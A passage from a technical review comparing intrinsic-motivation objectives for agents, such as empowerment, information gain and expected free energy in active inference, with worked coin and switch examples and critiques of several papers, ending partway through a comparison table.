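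*Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) draws a similar distinction for noisy environments, between the average empowerment of the possible next states and the empowerment of the averaged dynamics. It recommends choosing actions by the first. It also hypothesises that an agent maximising empowerment could come to explore if its calculation accounted for how learning would change its model. The reversed switch is a simple case where this works. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also notes that exploring a poorly known state can benefit an agent's long-term empowerment, but says there was little theory beyond such qualitative insights.

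*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) instead changes the empowerment score itself, raising it where the agent's model is uncertain. As uncertainty grows, the score moves from the calculated empowerment towards the highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of action sequences. For the reversed switch with unknown wiring, that maximum is 1 bit, which is the empowerment the agent will have after testing the switch. But a switch connected to nothing would receive the same bonus until the agent learned that it did nothing, because the bonus depends on how uncertain the agent is, not on whether resolving the uncertainty would give it more control.

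*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck and colleagues) rewards an agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. In simple grid worlds, the agent remained interested in the whole space but concentrated on areas where it perceived more influence, and avoided very random areas and traps that would limit its control. This reward is closer to the difference between Emp(b′) and Emp(b) than a reward for all information would be. The two are still not the same, because the agent is also rewarded for discovering that its empowerment is lower than it thought.

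### Why the objectives remain different

These identities don't imply that maximising one term maximises another. If an observation has K possible values, the three terms can't total more than log₂ K bits, so for a single lamp, more control now leaves less to learn from the next observation. An agent choosing between a switch it understands and a reliable one it has never tried prefers the familiar switch if it maximises its present empowerment, and the untried one if it maximises information gain. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that curiosity and empowerment produced distinct patterns of exploration in an agent with a hand-built model, and that using both improved exploration.

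An agent can also gain information without gaining any control. If it tosses a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, it gains 1 bit about the coin's type, but it has no influence over the next toss either before or after. In the identity, I(Θ;O | A) and I(Θ;O) are then both 1 bit and cancel. Similarly, in active learning, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD can reduce uncertainty about parameters that hardly affect the predictions of interest, because it doesn't account for which inputs those predictions will be about.

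## Deriving several objectives from one divergence

The identity in the previous section relates objectives that researchers had proposed separately. Hafner and colleagues instead try to derive them from a single KL divergence, which their agent minimises. They get different objectives by changing which variables the divergence covers.

### The joint divergence and its split

Let O stand for all observations and Z for the other random variables that belong to the agent, such as its actions or its beliefs about hidden states and parameters. Hafner and colleagues call these other variables latents. The actual distribution p(o, z) describes how observations and latents really come about. The agent can change parts of it through its policy and its beliefs. The target distribution τ(o, z) describes how they should come about. The agent minimises

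D = KL[p(O,Z) ‖ τ(O,Z)]

If we write p(o, z) as p(z) · p(o | z) and τ(o, z) as τ(o) · τ(z | o), the logarithm splits into two terms:

D = E KL[p(O | z) ‖ τ(O)] − E[log₂ τ(z | o) − log₂ p(z)]

The first is a preference term, which is small if the observations follow the preferred distribution τ(O) for every value of z. The second is a lower bound on I(O;Z), of the same kind as the decoder bound for empowerment. The bound is exact if τ(z | o) is the true posterior over latents given observations.

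Suppose the agent tosses the drawn coin once, Z is the coin's type, and the target makes heads and tails equally likely. The preference term is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 0.311 bits, so D is 0.189 bits.

The target is both a model and a statement of preferences. If the agent can't influence its observations, it can lower D only by improving its beliefs, and the problem reduces to minimising variational free energy. Otherwise, it can also lower D by acting. Hafner and colleagues take this view from active inference, in which the agent uses perception to fit its beliefs to the world and action to bring the world closer to those beliefs.

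### The choice of latent variable

| Latent | How the target treats it | Objective for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Linked to observations | Information gain about parameters |
| Hidden states | Linked to observations | Information gain about states |
| Actions | Predicted from observations | Realised empowerment |
| Skills | Predicted from observations | Skill discovery |
| Actions | Independent of observations | Action entropy |

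For parameters, the second term of the split is the information gain I(O;Θ | a), provided that the belief about Θ in the actual distribution depends on future observations. In the formula that Hafner and colleagues give for this case, it doesn't. Taken literally, the formula makes O and Θ independent, so the information gain would be zero. Their general derivation avoids the problem because its beliefs depend on all observations.

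The mutual information also divides into a past and a future part:

I(O₋,O₊;Z) = I(O₋;Z) + I(O₊;Z | O₋)

The past observations O₋ are fixed, so the agent can increase the first part only by forming beliefs that account for them, which is learning. It can increase the second by seeking more informative future observations O₊, which is exploration. Hafner and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns about a variable should also explore to gain information about it. Otherwise its objective for an observation changes when the observation passes from the future into the past. Actions and skills have no past part, because the agent knows them once it has carried them out.

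If the latents are actions, τ(a | o) predicts the action from the resulting observations, and the second term is a bound on I(O;A) under the agent's actual policy. This quantity is realised, or on-policy, empowerment, whereas the original definition uses the channel capacity. Hafner and colleagues also use all future observations, not just the last one. The derivation for skills replaces the action with a skill label and adds a term that keeps the actions close to a prior.

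The last row of the table comes from a target whose guess about the action ignores the observation, so that τ(a | o) = τ(a). With N equally likely actions under τ, the second term becomes

E[log₂ τ(a) − log₂ p(a)] = H(A) − log₂ N

This contains no information about O, and Hafner and colleagues also copy the environment's dynamics p(o | a) into this target, where they cancel against the same factor in p. The remaining terms, action entropy and any expected reward, form the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning. An agent with eight disconnected buttons gets the full 3 bits of action entropy by pressing them at random, even though the buttons do nothing.

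### The two terms together

The derivation finds each information term inside D, but an agent that minimises D minimises both terms. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, split the same divergence in another way:

D = KL[p(O) ‖ τ(O)] + E KL[p(Z | o) ‖ τ(Z | o)]

If the target infers the latents correctly, the second term is zero and D doesn't depend on Z at all. The mutual information that the agent seemed to maximise is also part of the preference term, with the opposite sign, so it cancels. With K equally preferred observations, what remains is

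D = log₂ K − H(O)

The table shows this for single tosses with correct inference and equal preferences for heads and tails, in bits.

| What the agent tosses | Preference term | Mutual information | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-headed or a two-tailed coin, at its own choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One coin, two-headed or two-tailed, type unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The drawn coin | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
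| A two-headed coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Control, learning and noise all lower D equally. Over two tosses, the agent even prefers the fair coin (D = 0 bits) to the coin of unknown type (D = 1 bit), because the unknown coin's second toss is predictable from the first. The agent behaves like the Shannon version of the knowledge-seeking agent.

Hafner and colleagues expect an agent whose target is a learned world model to avoid observations that its model class can't predict. But a model that correctly describes static as random fits it perfectly, so minimizing the divergence discourages static only to the extent that the target assigns it low weight. To make an agent seek information gain or empowerment, a designer has to keep the second term of the first split and drop or replace the preference term. VIME, for example, adds information gain to an external reward.

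### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge and colleagues ask a related question, which is why some objectives for control lead to exploration while others don't. They describe two ways to turn preferences c(o) into an objective. An evidence objective maximises the expected log preference, E[log₂ c(o)]. A divergence objective minimises the difference between the predicted and the preferred distribution:

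KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)] = −E[log₂ c(o)] − H(O | a)

Active inference calls this term risk. It differs from the evidence objective by the entropy of the observations, so an agent that minimises it seeks future observations that are varied as well as preferred.

In a numerical illustration, Millidge and colleagues gave an agent preferences with two peaks, one at 1 and one at 4, and let it adjust its predicted distribution freely. The prediction collapsed to a sharp spike at the highest point under the evidence objective, but matched both peaks almost exactly under the divergence objective.

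Their explanation of information seeking starts from this extra entropy, which includes the information gain I(O;X | a) about any hidden state X. An agent that maximises the entropy therefore has a reason to increase that gain. An evidence objective lacks the entropy, so it doesn't reward information directly, though a closed-loop agent may still seek information as a means to later reward, as explained earlier. Millidge and colleagues go further and state that an evidence objective requires the agent to minimise information gain, but this doesn't follow. They write the evidence objective as a negative divergence minus an entropy, and the negative divergence already contains the same entropy with a plus sign, so the two cancel.

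The other half of the explanation also has a gap, because H(O | a) includes noise. Millidge and colleagues mention the noise but don't examine how it affects exploration. In the earlier example with the two cameras and the photograph, where the agent prefers heads with probability 0.8, the evidence objective selects the photograph, which has the lowest average surprise. The divergence objective scores all three actions equally because they have the same risk, although one reveals the coin, one partly reveals it and one reveals nothing. Only expected free energy distinguishes the two cameras, because it adds the ambiguity H(O | X, a) to the risk, which cancels the reward for noise. A divergence objective removes the evidence objective's bias against varied observations, but it doesn't direct the agent to the informative ones.

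The three objectives have a fixed order if beliefs are exact and observations discrete:

risk ≤ expected free energy ≤ average surprise

Millidge and colleagues claim instead that expected free energy is an upper bound on the divergence objective only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. But their equation gives the opposite condition, that the information gain must not exceed this entropy, which always holds under the assumptions above.

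They also suggest that divergence objectives explain probability matching. If one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time, although always choosing the first would earn more. A divergence objective predicts this only for some preferences. If the preferences concern only whether a reward arrives, matching is optimal for an agent that wants a reward exactly 82% of the time, while an agent that wants one 90% of the time or more always chooses the better option. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence about what people prefer.

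### Constrained entropy maximisation

Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* looks for what empowerment, active inference and a third approach have in common. The third is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. Leaving out the discount on later steps, its reward for each step is

α · H(A | x) + β · H(X′ | x, A)

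where α and β are weights. Kiefer argues that all three approaches maximise an entropy under some constraint. An empowered agent keeps its observations varied but controllable. An active inference agent keeps its beliefs about states as open as its model and preferences allow.

Kiefer finds a hidden constraint in the maximum occupancy principle. The modeller divides the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, and this division keeps the agent alive. In the experiments that support the principle, death is a state with no available actions. It has zero entropy forever, so the agent avoids it. Physically, though, a dying organism disperses into its surroundings and the total entropy rises, so an agent that maximised entropy without limits should favour dying.

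This is a good argument about that principle, but the description the objectives share, constrained entropy maximisation, is very broad. It covers any objective built from mutual information, because every mutual information is one entropy minus another. The objectives differ in which entropy the agent should raise and which it should hold down, and the description doesn't specify either.

Kiefer also makes a more specific claim, that maximising empowerment is "closely related" to minimising expected free energy. With flat preferences, expected free energy reduces to information gain about states, I(O;X | a). Kiefer reasons that an agent that chooses its actions also chooses the states that follow, so informative states amount to informative actions. The identity from the previous section, with X as the only hidden quantity, allows a direct check:

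I(O;A) = H(O) − I(O;X | A) − H(O | X, A)

Ambiguity, the last term, counts against both objectives. Information gain improves expected free energy by lowering it, but here it is subtracted and so reduces the objective. If the agent watches a fair coin through a clean camera and X is the face that comes up, it gains 1 bit about the state per toss but has no control. If it instead chooses between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, it has 1 bit of control but learns nothing from the toss once it has chosen.

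Kiefer reaches a closer relation by incorrectly writing the mutual information between policies and observations as H(A) − H(O | A), where A is the policy and O is the observation. The correct forms, which Kiefer gives earlier in the same paper, are H(A) − H(A | O) and H(O) − H(O | A). Suppose the agent chooses between two policies with equal probability and makes the same observation after either. Kiefer's formula gives 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero. The formula is correct if H(A | O) equals H(O | A), for instance in a world without noise where every policy leads to a different observation. In such a world, empowerment depends only on the number of policies, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another unless the number of policies differs between them.

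Part of the claim comes from the appendix of *Sophisticated Inference*, which Kiefer quotes as calling empowerment "a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk". The appendix uses a generalised free energy, which adds up expected free energy over a distribution of policies and subtracts the entropy of that distribution:

F = E[G(a)] − H(A)

If all policies are equally risky, minimising F means maximising H(A) minus the expected ambiguity. This has the same fault as Kiefer's formula, since an agent with disconnected buttons does best by pressing them at random. The general case is even less favourable to the claim. The average risk of the policies is

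E KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)] = KL[q(O) ‖ c(O)] + I(O;A)

so the mutual information between policies and outcomes counts as a cost. The appendix itself concludes that policies and outcomes become independent when the bound is minimal, which means that the agent has no influence over the outcome at all.

Other authors treat empowerment and expected free energy as separate quantities. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) treats empowerment as the more direct measure of control and expected free energy as emphasising information gain. Wilson and colleagues' agent chooses actions by expected free energy, and they measure empowerment separately. They aim to show that exploration increases empowerment and that empowerment in turn enables exploration. This is possible, since knowledge can increase control, but the effect would depend on the environment and would not make the two objectives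 equivalent.

### The claim about universal agents

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. It concerns AIXI, the reward-maximising universal agent described earlier, and Self-AIXI, a 2023 version that plans less. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture ζ of possible policies and updates it by observing its own actions. It then chooses the action with the highest value, assuming that it will later behave as ζ predicts.

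Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that compares ζ with the optimal policy π\*, and relate it to a quantity that they call variational empowerment:

variational empowerment = mutual information − E Σ KL[π\* ‖ ζ]

The sum runs over the steps of an action sequence, and the mutual information is between that sequence and the resulting history. They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\*, the divergence vanishes and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal agents seek power for its own sake, not only because it helps them get reward.

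The argument has three parts, some much better supported than others. The first is that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to the optimal value. Hayashi and Takahashi take this result from the 2023 work, where it holds under suitable assumptions about the environments and policies the agent considers.

The second part, that the divergence between the policies vanishes, is stated without proof and doesn't follow from the first. Suppose two levers always give the same reward. If π\* pulls the left lever and Self-AIXI settles on the right, their rewards are equal, but KL[π\* ‖ ζ] grows as ζ becomes more certain that the agent will pull the right lever. The added term can't be relied on to prevent this, because with the positive weight given in the main definition, it penalises the actions that π\* favours more than ζ does. The appendix also describes the weight as negative in one place.

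The third part, the link to empowerment, fails even if the divergence vanishes. The divergence is only the gap between a bound and the mutual information, so closing it makes the bound accurate without increasing the mutual information, just as a better decoder doesn't give a robot more influence. Suppose AIXI can choose between an empty hall and a closet that gives a reward at every step but where all actions have the same result. It goes to the closet and stays there. Its policy is optimal and the gap can be zero, but its empowerment is zero bits.

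Another problem is that Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment as the capacity, with a maximum over all action distributions, but then insert the optimal policy. They also use this policy in place of the decoder, which guesses an action from its result, whereas a policy gives the action's probability before the result. For a single action, the probabilities before and after the result are then identical, so the mutual information is zero in every environment. The paper therefore doesn't show that universal agents maximise empowerment under either the original definition or the realised one. Such an agent may still seek power as a means to reward, which is the older explanation that Hayashi and Takahashi want to supplement.

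### The objection from generality

Hafner and colleagues' framework doesn't depend on a faulty identity, but we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it minimises some joint divergence. For any system that has settled into stable behaviour, we can choose its actual distribution as the target, which makes D zero. For example, a robot that spins in place forever minimises its divergence from a target in which it does exactly that. The same is true of a thermostat, or of an agent that maximises the capacity-based empowerment that the framework otherwise leaves out.

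Hafner and colleagues accept this, writing that without limits on the targets their framework "is general and can describe any system". They reply that the framework makes the target explicit. Someone who proposes a new objective has to say which variables are latent, which distribution the agent is trying to reach and which terms follow from that choice. This makes objectives easier to compare. For example, maximum entropy reinforcement learning and realised empowerment can use the same policy and environment, and differ in whether the target links actions to observations.

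The reply justifies the framework as a way to classify objectives. To explain why agents explore, the framework would need a reason to expect one target rather than another, and the divergence doesn't provide one. The information terms appear because the chosen targets link latents to observations.

The paper also contains no experiments. Hafner and colleagues point to the practical success of the methods they classify, but researchers developed those methods separately, and many optimise one or two terms of D instead of the whole, so the results are evidence for those terms. The paper leaves open whether minimising D as a whole works better and how other divergences compare.

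They do offer one falsifiable hypothesis, that intelligent agents use especially expressive world models as their targets. If this is right, an agent that is free to choose should encounter each kind of observation about as often as its model predicts. To test this, a researcher would have to measure the model separately from the behaviour, because a target inferred from the behaviour would automatically fit that behaviour.

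## Choosing actions by variational inference

An active inference agent infers its next action in the same minimisation that updates its beliefs, rather than scoring its options first and then picking one. Papers on active inference have suggested that only expected free energy G fits this procedure. For that to be true, either the procedure must fail with other objectives, or G must follow from the variational free energy F that governs perception.

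### The softmax action prior

Biehl and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 2015 version of active inference as ordinary variational inference. The generative model used so far has an obstacle built into it, because it treats future actions as inputs. If we give each action sequence a fixed prior probability q(a), past experience has no effect on it:

q(a | h) = q(a)

An agent with this model can update it forever without learning anything about what to do next. Biehl and colleagues therefore put the softmax rule into the model itself, as a prior over future actions:

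q(a | h) = exp(γ · Q(a, h)) / Z

The agent previously applied the rule after inference, but the rule is now an assumption within the model about which actions the agent will take. This construction is odd in two ways. The agent needs the complete posteriors of the old model to get Q(a, h), so one arrow of the network contains a whole Bayesian inference. The model also changes at every time step, because the arrow always leads from the record to the actions not yet taken. Biehl and colleagues see no logical problem with either feature.

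They then approximate the agent's beliefs with r(x₋, θ | φ), as before, and its future actions with a second distribution r(a | ψ). The free energy of the new model is

F(φ, ψ) = F(φ) + KL[r(A | ψ) ‖ q(A | h)]

where F(φ) is the ordinary free energy of the past observations. The two terms share no parameters, so the minimisation falls apart into two. One updates the beliefs, and the other makes r(a | ψ) match the softmax distribution. In nats, the second term is

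KL[r(A | ψ) ‖ q(A | h)] = −H(A) − γ · E_r[Q(a, h)] + ln Z

so the agent favours valuable sequences while keeping its choice as random as it can.

This is valid variational inference, but it's useless in practice because Q(a, h) is the exact value, and computing it requires the exact inference that the approximation was meant to avoid. Biehl and colleagues call the approximate beliefs "mere ornament" because they play no part in choosing the action.

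### The functional that active inference minimises

The remedy is to compute the action values from the approximate beliefs:

q(a | φ) = exp(γ · Q(a, φ)) / Z(φ)

An agent could find the best beliefs φ\* first, insert them here, and then choose an action. Active inference instead minimises over φ and ψ together:

F(φ) + KL[r(A | ψ) ‖ q(A | φ)]

Biehl and colleagues point out that this is, strictly speaking, no longer a variational free energy. In ordinary variational inference the model stays fixed while the agent adjusts its approximation, which is why F is an upper bound on the surprise of the data. Here φ appears in both the approximation and the model, so an agent that changes its beliefs also changes the model it is trying to fit. Biehl and colleagues could neither find nor construct a generative model for which ordinary variational inference gives this procedure.

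Often the difference has no effect. If r(a | ψ) can represent every softmax distribution, the divergence can be zero for any beliefs, so the joint minimum is at the same φ\* as before. The agent then acts as it would under the two-step procedure.

If r(a | ψ) is more restricted, the agent's values can distort its beliefs. In an extreme case, the agent has seen the drawn coin land heads once and can now toss either that coin or one it knows to be fair. It values information gain, with γ = 10, but r(a | ψ) can only give the two coins equal probability. The correct belief gives the two-headed type a probability of ⅔, and the softmax prior then gives the drawn coin 96%, which r(a | ψ) can't match. The joint minimum instead gives the two-headed type a probability of about 98%, so the agent becomes nearly certain without any new evidence. With that belief, it has almost nothing left to learn from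 the drawn coin, so equal probabilities fit the prior much better.

A milder form of this can occur in the 2015 version, which treats γ as another unknown. Its approximation makes γ independent of the actions, although the actions depend on γ in the model, so the divergence usually can't reach zero.

This construction requires only a function Q, which can be empowerment, predictive information or information gain about parameters just as well as expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues found no indication that these alternatives couldn't be used in active inference, but warn that standard algorithms for variational inference may fail on the joint functional, because it isn't a standard variational problem.

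### The free energy of the future

Even if active inference runs with any objective, there could still be a reason to prefer G. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must believe its future actions will minimise it too. Otherwise it would choose actions that fail to do so, which contradicts the premise that it minimises free energy.

The argument needs a definition of the free energy of observations that haven't happened yet. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues object that the literature simply assumes this to be G. They require a proper extension of F to keep two properties: it should measure the divergence of the agent's posterior from its generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. Their candidate, the free energy of the future, differs from G in one place:

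F_future(a) = E[log₂ r(x | o) − log₂ c(o, x)]

G(a) = E[log₂ q(x | a) − log₂ c(o, x)]

F_future contains the belief about the state after the observation, as F does, and G contains the prediction before it. If inference is exact, the two are related by

G(a) = F_future(a) − I(O;X | a)

so the information gain in G is, as Millidge and colleagues put it, "present by construction". They go further and argue that the natural extension discourages exploration. Writing the biased model as c(o, x) = c(o | x) · q(x | a) gives

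F_future(a) = −E[log₂ c(o | x)] + I(O;X | a)

in which information gain is a cost, as complexity is in perception.

This stronger claim depends on the biased model. With the model that Millidge and colleagues use for G, c(o) · q(x | o, a), the first term includes the information gain with a minus sign, so the information gain cancels out. F_future is then the average surprise under the preferences, −E[log₂ c(o)]. In the earlier example with a preference of 0.8 for heads, the clean and the smudged camera both have an F_future of 1.322 bits, although one provides 1 bit of information and the other 0.278, so the agent is indifferent to information rather than averse to it.

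A real penalty appears if the biased model treats observations as independent of states, so that c(o | x) = c(o). The loss is then 2.322 bits for the clean camera and 1.600 bits for the smudged one, so the agent prefers the worse camera. In either case, extending F into the future gives the agent no reward for information, and this is enough to refute the reductio.

With exact inference, G is also a lower bound on the average surprise, so reducing it does not limit how high that surprise can be. F_future is an upper bound, so reducing it does lower that limit. When the preference for heads was 0.7, the clean camera had a lower G than the photograph (0.126 against 0.515 bits) but a higher average surprise (1.126 against 0.515 bits). Millidge and colleagues accept that choosing an action with higher surprise may be worthwhile, since exploration can be a disadvantage now and help later. But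 other researchers give the same informal reason for adding an exploration bonus to a reward.

They also examine an attempt to derive G directly as a bound on surprise, using the predicted state q(x | a) in place of the posterior. This gives the right expression inside the average, but the average is over observations and states drawn separately. Turning it into G requires assuming either that observations are independent of states or that an observation leaves the belief about the state unchanged. Under either assumption, I(O;X | a) is zero, so the derivation works only when the term it should explain is absent.

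Another defence comes from physics. In their 2022 account of the free energy principle, Friston and colleagues call expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function for selecting autonomous paths of least action", meaning the most likely paths of a system that acts. On this view, G describes how certain systems behave and doesn't have to be a bound on surprise. Millidge and colleagues had already considered a related argument, which uses the steady state to which a system tends to derive G as a special case of a Gibbs free energy. They reply that one then has to justify the Gibbs free energy as an objective.

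### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose to start from a different idea, that an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants. The free energy of the expected future is

F_expected(a) = KL[q(O,X | a) ‖ c(O,X)]

This is the joint divergence of the previous section with hidden states as the latents. If we treat c(o) as the target for the observations in every state, and assume exact inference, it splits into

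F_expected(a) = E KL[q(O | x, a) ‖ c(O)] − I(O;X | a)

The second term is the same information gain as in G, from which Millidge and colleagues conclude that the two objectives lead to identical epistemic behaviour. But the first term differs from that of G by the ambiguity:

F_expected(a) = G(a) − H(O | X, a) = KL[q(O | a) ‖ c(O)]

Only the risk remains, and it doesn't distinguish the clean camera from the smudged one, as the previous section explained. Millidge and colleagues describe the extra entropy as further encouraging exploration, but it rewards noisy observations.

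Unlike G, F_expected becomes the ordinary free energy F when the observation is already known, provided that the agent doesn't prefer a different observation to the present one. A single formula can then serve for both perception and planning. G doesn't reduce to F because it compares the model with the belief held before the observation. If an agent used the form of G to interpret a toss of the drawn coin, its score would be −E_r[log₂ q(o | θ)], with no complexity term to hold the belief near the prior. After one heads, the belief that the coin is certainly two-headed would have the lowest score.

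Millidge and colleagues suggest one could even argue that the free energy principle requires F_expected, but they leave open which functional it requires, if any. Like Biehl and colleagues, they encourage experiments with different objectives.

### Four formulas and their common root

The dispute over the origin of G is harder to settle because the literature has several versions of it. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) tried to find one definition from which all the common versions follow. They consider four versions, three of which the earlier section on G covered: information gain with preferences, risk over observations with ambiguity, and risk over states with ambiguity. The fourth is the negative entropy of the states minus the expected log probability of states and observations under the agent's preferences.

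The derivations distinguish a forecast distribution, which describes what the agent predicts, from a target distribution, which describes what it wants. Papers often write P(o) for both and then apply Bayes' rule with terms from each, which can produce impossible probabilities. In the clean camera example, the coin is equally likely to show either face, and the target distribution gives tails a probability of 0.2. If 0.2 is used as the denominator in Bayes' rule, a reading of "tails" gives the tails face a probability of 1 · 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

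Champion and colleagues find two partial solutions. In the first, all four versions follow from one definition, but nobody has yet justified that definition, and the agent's preferences over observations must be compatible with the way states produce observations in its model. For example, if preferred readings have to come from preferred states through the smudged camera, no preference over the coin's face can make "heads" appear more than 80% of the time. In the second, the root definition has a known justification, but it yields only the version with risk over states and the version with the entropy of the states. It does not yield the version with information gain, which active inference uses to explain exploration.

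### Generalised free energy and epistemic priors

If F doesn't produce G by itself, one can change either F or the model. The first option goes back to the generalised free energy that Thomas Parr and Karl Friston proposed in 2019, which covers past and future in one functional. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe later methods that build on it by subtracting a mutual information term from F wherever the model concerns the future. The same subtraction turns F_future into G. The methods work, but they use different objectives for the past and the future.

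Nuijten and colleagues take the second option. They keep F and multiply the generative model by the preferences c(x) and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. In bits, these are

e₁(a) = 2^H_r(X | a)

e₂(x) = 2^(−H_r(O | x, Θ))

e₃(o, x) = 2^KL[r(Θ | o, x) ‖ r(Θ | x)]

The first favours plans that keep many states possible, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent something about the parameters. The free energy of the enlarged model is then

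F = E_r[G(a)] + E_r[log₂ r(o, x, a, θ) − log₂ q(o, x, a, θ)]

The second term, complexity, is a penalty for moving away from the original model. An earlier version of the paper, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), calls this result the "Expected Free Energy Theorem".

Nuijten and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first is a T-maze like the earlier one, but with a fully reliable cue. In the Reactivity Maze, moves can fail at random, and the agent can either take a safe reward of 0.33 or visit a cue and try for a reward of 1. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and open a door while seeing only the nearest cells. The table shows how often each method reached the right goal, over 200 episodes in the first two tasks and 100 in the third. The entropy correction is an existing remedy for planning methods that overestimate the probability of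 favourable random outcomes.

| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| F with preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| F with preferences and entropy correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| F with preferences and epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Usual planning with G | 100% | 61% | – |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | – |

The variational agents always visited the cue in both mazes when they had the epistemic priors, and never did without them. The usual planner also minimises G, but it evaluates fixed action sequences, and in the Reactivity Maze it visited the cue in only 66% of episodes. It undervalues the cue because it doesn't account for the agent's ability to react to what the cue shows. The variational method does, because it finds probabilities for each action in each state. In DoorKey the priors didn't help, and the agent took slightly longer with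 them, averaging 30.7 steps against 27.3. The agent learns where the key and door are by moving around, so it doesn't need a separate reason to look for information.

The method also handles larger problems than the other two planners. A full table of beliefs for the T-maze four steps ahead has 180,256 entries, and the number grows exponentially with the horizon. The growth is linear if the approximation links each time step only to the one before. This made DoorKey feasible. The implementations of the other two planners couldn't run on it because they have to list all states and observations.

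### Priors chosen to produce the objective

The result is much weaker as an explanation of why agents should minimise G. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that G would appear. Each factor supplies a term that F lacks.

Their version of G shows how little the method constrains the objective. It subtracts novelty from H(O | X, Θ, a), the uncertainty that remains when the parameters are known, so it subtracts novelty twice, whereas the formula given earlier subtracts it once. For a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, ignoring risk, their G is 0.189 bits, whereas omitting e₃ would give the usual 0.5 bits. Both versions have equally valid derivations, so the derivations give no reason to choose one over the other.

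The priors also depend on r, the agent's approximate belief, so there is no fixed model whose surprise F could bound. For the same reason, Biehl and colleagues deny that the active inference functional is a variational free energy. Nuijten and colleagues reply that the dependence on r is unavoidable, because the value of information concerns how beliefs would change. That is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that G doesn't come from ordinary inference in a fixed model. Normalising the priors would cause a further difficulty, since their normalising constants also depend on r and would add to the quantity being minimised.

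Minimising the enlarged F also doesn't always minimise G for the predictions the agent's model supports. The agent can lower F by predicting better outcomes than the model supports, even though this increases the complexity term. Suppose a plan leads to a fair coin toss that the agent will see perfectly, and its preferences give heads a probability of 0.8. F is then lowest when the agent predicts heads with probability ⅔. With preferences alone, that probability would be 0.8, so the priors reduce the agent's optimism in this case but don't remove it.

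The most recent work, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), extends the method to three groups of unknown parameters and adds one prior for every factor of the objective that the model doesn't already contain. It also corrects for the entropy of the actions, because F otherwise rewards an agent for acting at random. The objective determines which priors and corrections the model needs.

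The same device therefore admits empowerment and predictive information. For any action value M(a) computed from the agent's beliefs, we can drop the preferences and the three priors and multiply the model by a single factor, e(a) = 2^M(a). The free energy becomes

F = −E_r[M(a)] + E_r[log₂ r(o, x, a, θ) − log₂ q(o, x, a, θ)]

If the agent doesn't distort its predictions and starts with equal probabilities for all plans, the minimum is at r(a) ∝ 2^M(a), which is the softmax action prior again. The robot between the closet and the hall, where empowerment is 1 and 2.32 bits respectively, would enter the hall with a probability of 5/7, or 71%. If M is predictive information, the agent choosing between the drawn coin and the known coin would toss the drawn coin twice with a probability of 26%, barely above the 25% of a random choice, because the advantage is only 0.074 bits. A designer who wants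 a stronger preference has to multiply M by a constant, which the derivation doesn't supply.

An agent that adjusts its beliefs and actions together could also exaggerate its own influence. Suppose every plan leaves the agent in front of the switch that works with a probability of ½. With empowerment as M, the agent minimises F by raising this probability to about ⅔, although it has seen no new evidence. If it updates its beliefs first and then computes M, as in Biehl and colleagues' two-step version, the probability stays at ½.

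## The objectives compared in the same environments

Objectives with different formulas can still lead an agent to make the same choice. To see where they disagree, suppose an agent stands in a corridor with seven doors. Its first action chooses a room, where it gets two readings, O₁ and O₂, each 0 or 1. Between them it takes a second action, "up" or "down", which has an effect in only one of the rooms. The agent knows how every room works, except for the unknowns described below.

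### Seven rooms

- Dark room: both readings are always 0.
- Static in the sensor: nothing in the room changes, but a broken sensor produces each reading by a fair coin flip.
- Constant shown twice: the room has a fixed number Θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both readings show it.
- Constant shown late: the first reading is always 0, and only the second shows Θ.
- Alternating lamp: a lamp changes between off (0) and on (1) at every step, and the agent doesn't know which comes first.
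- Working switch: a lamp is off at the first reading, and the second action decides whether it is on at the second.
- Static in the state: a fair coin flip turns a lamp on or off at each step, and a perfect sensor shows the result.

The next table gives five scores for each room, in bits, with the two readings counted jointly. The scores were calculated for this report from the formulas in the earlier sections. The last two columns give the two preference-free versions of expected free energy from the earlier section: −H(O | X, Θ, a), which deletes the risk term, and I(O;X,Θ | a), which uses flat preferences. Higher is better in both.

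| Room | Information gain about Θ | Predictive information | Empowerment | Risk deleted | Preferences flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static in the sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Constant shown twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant shown late | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternating lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Working switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
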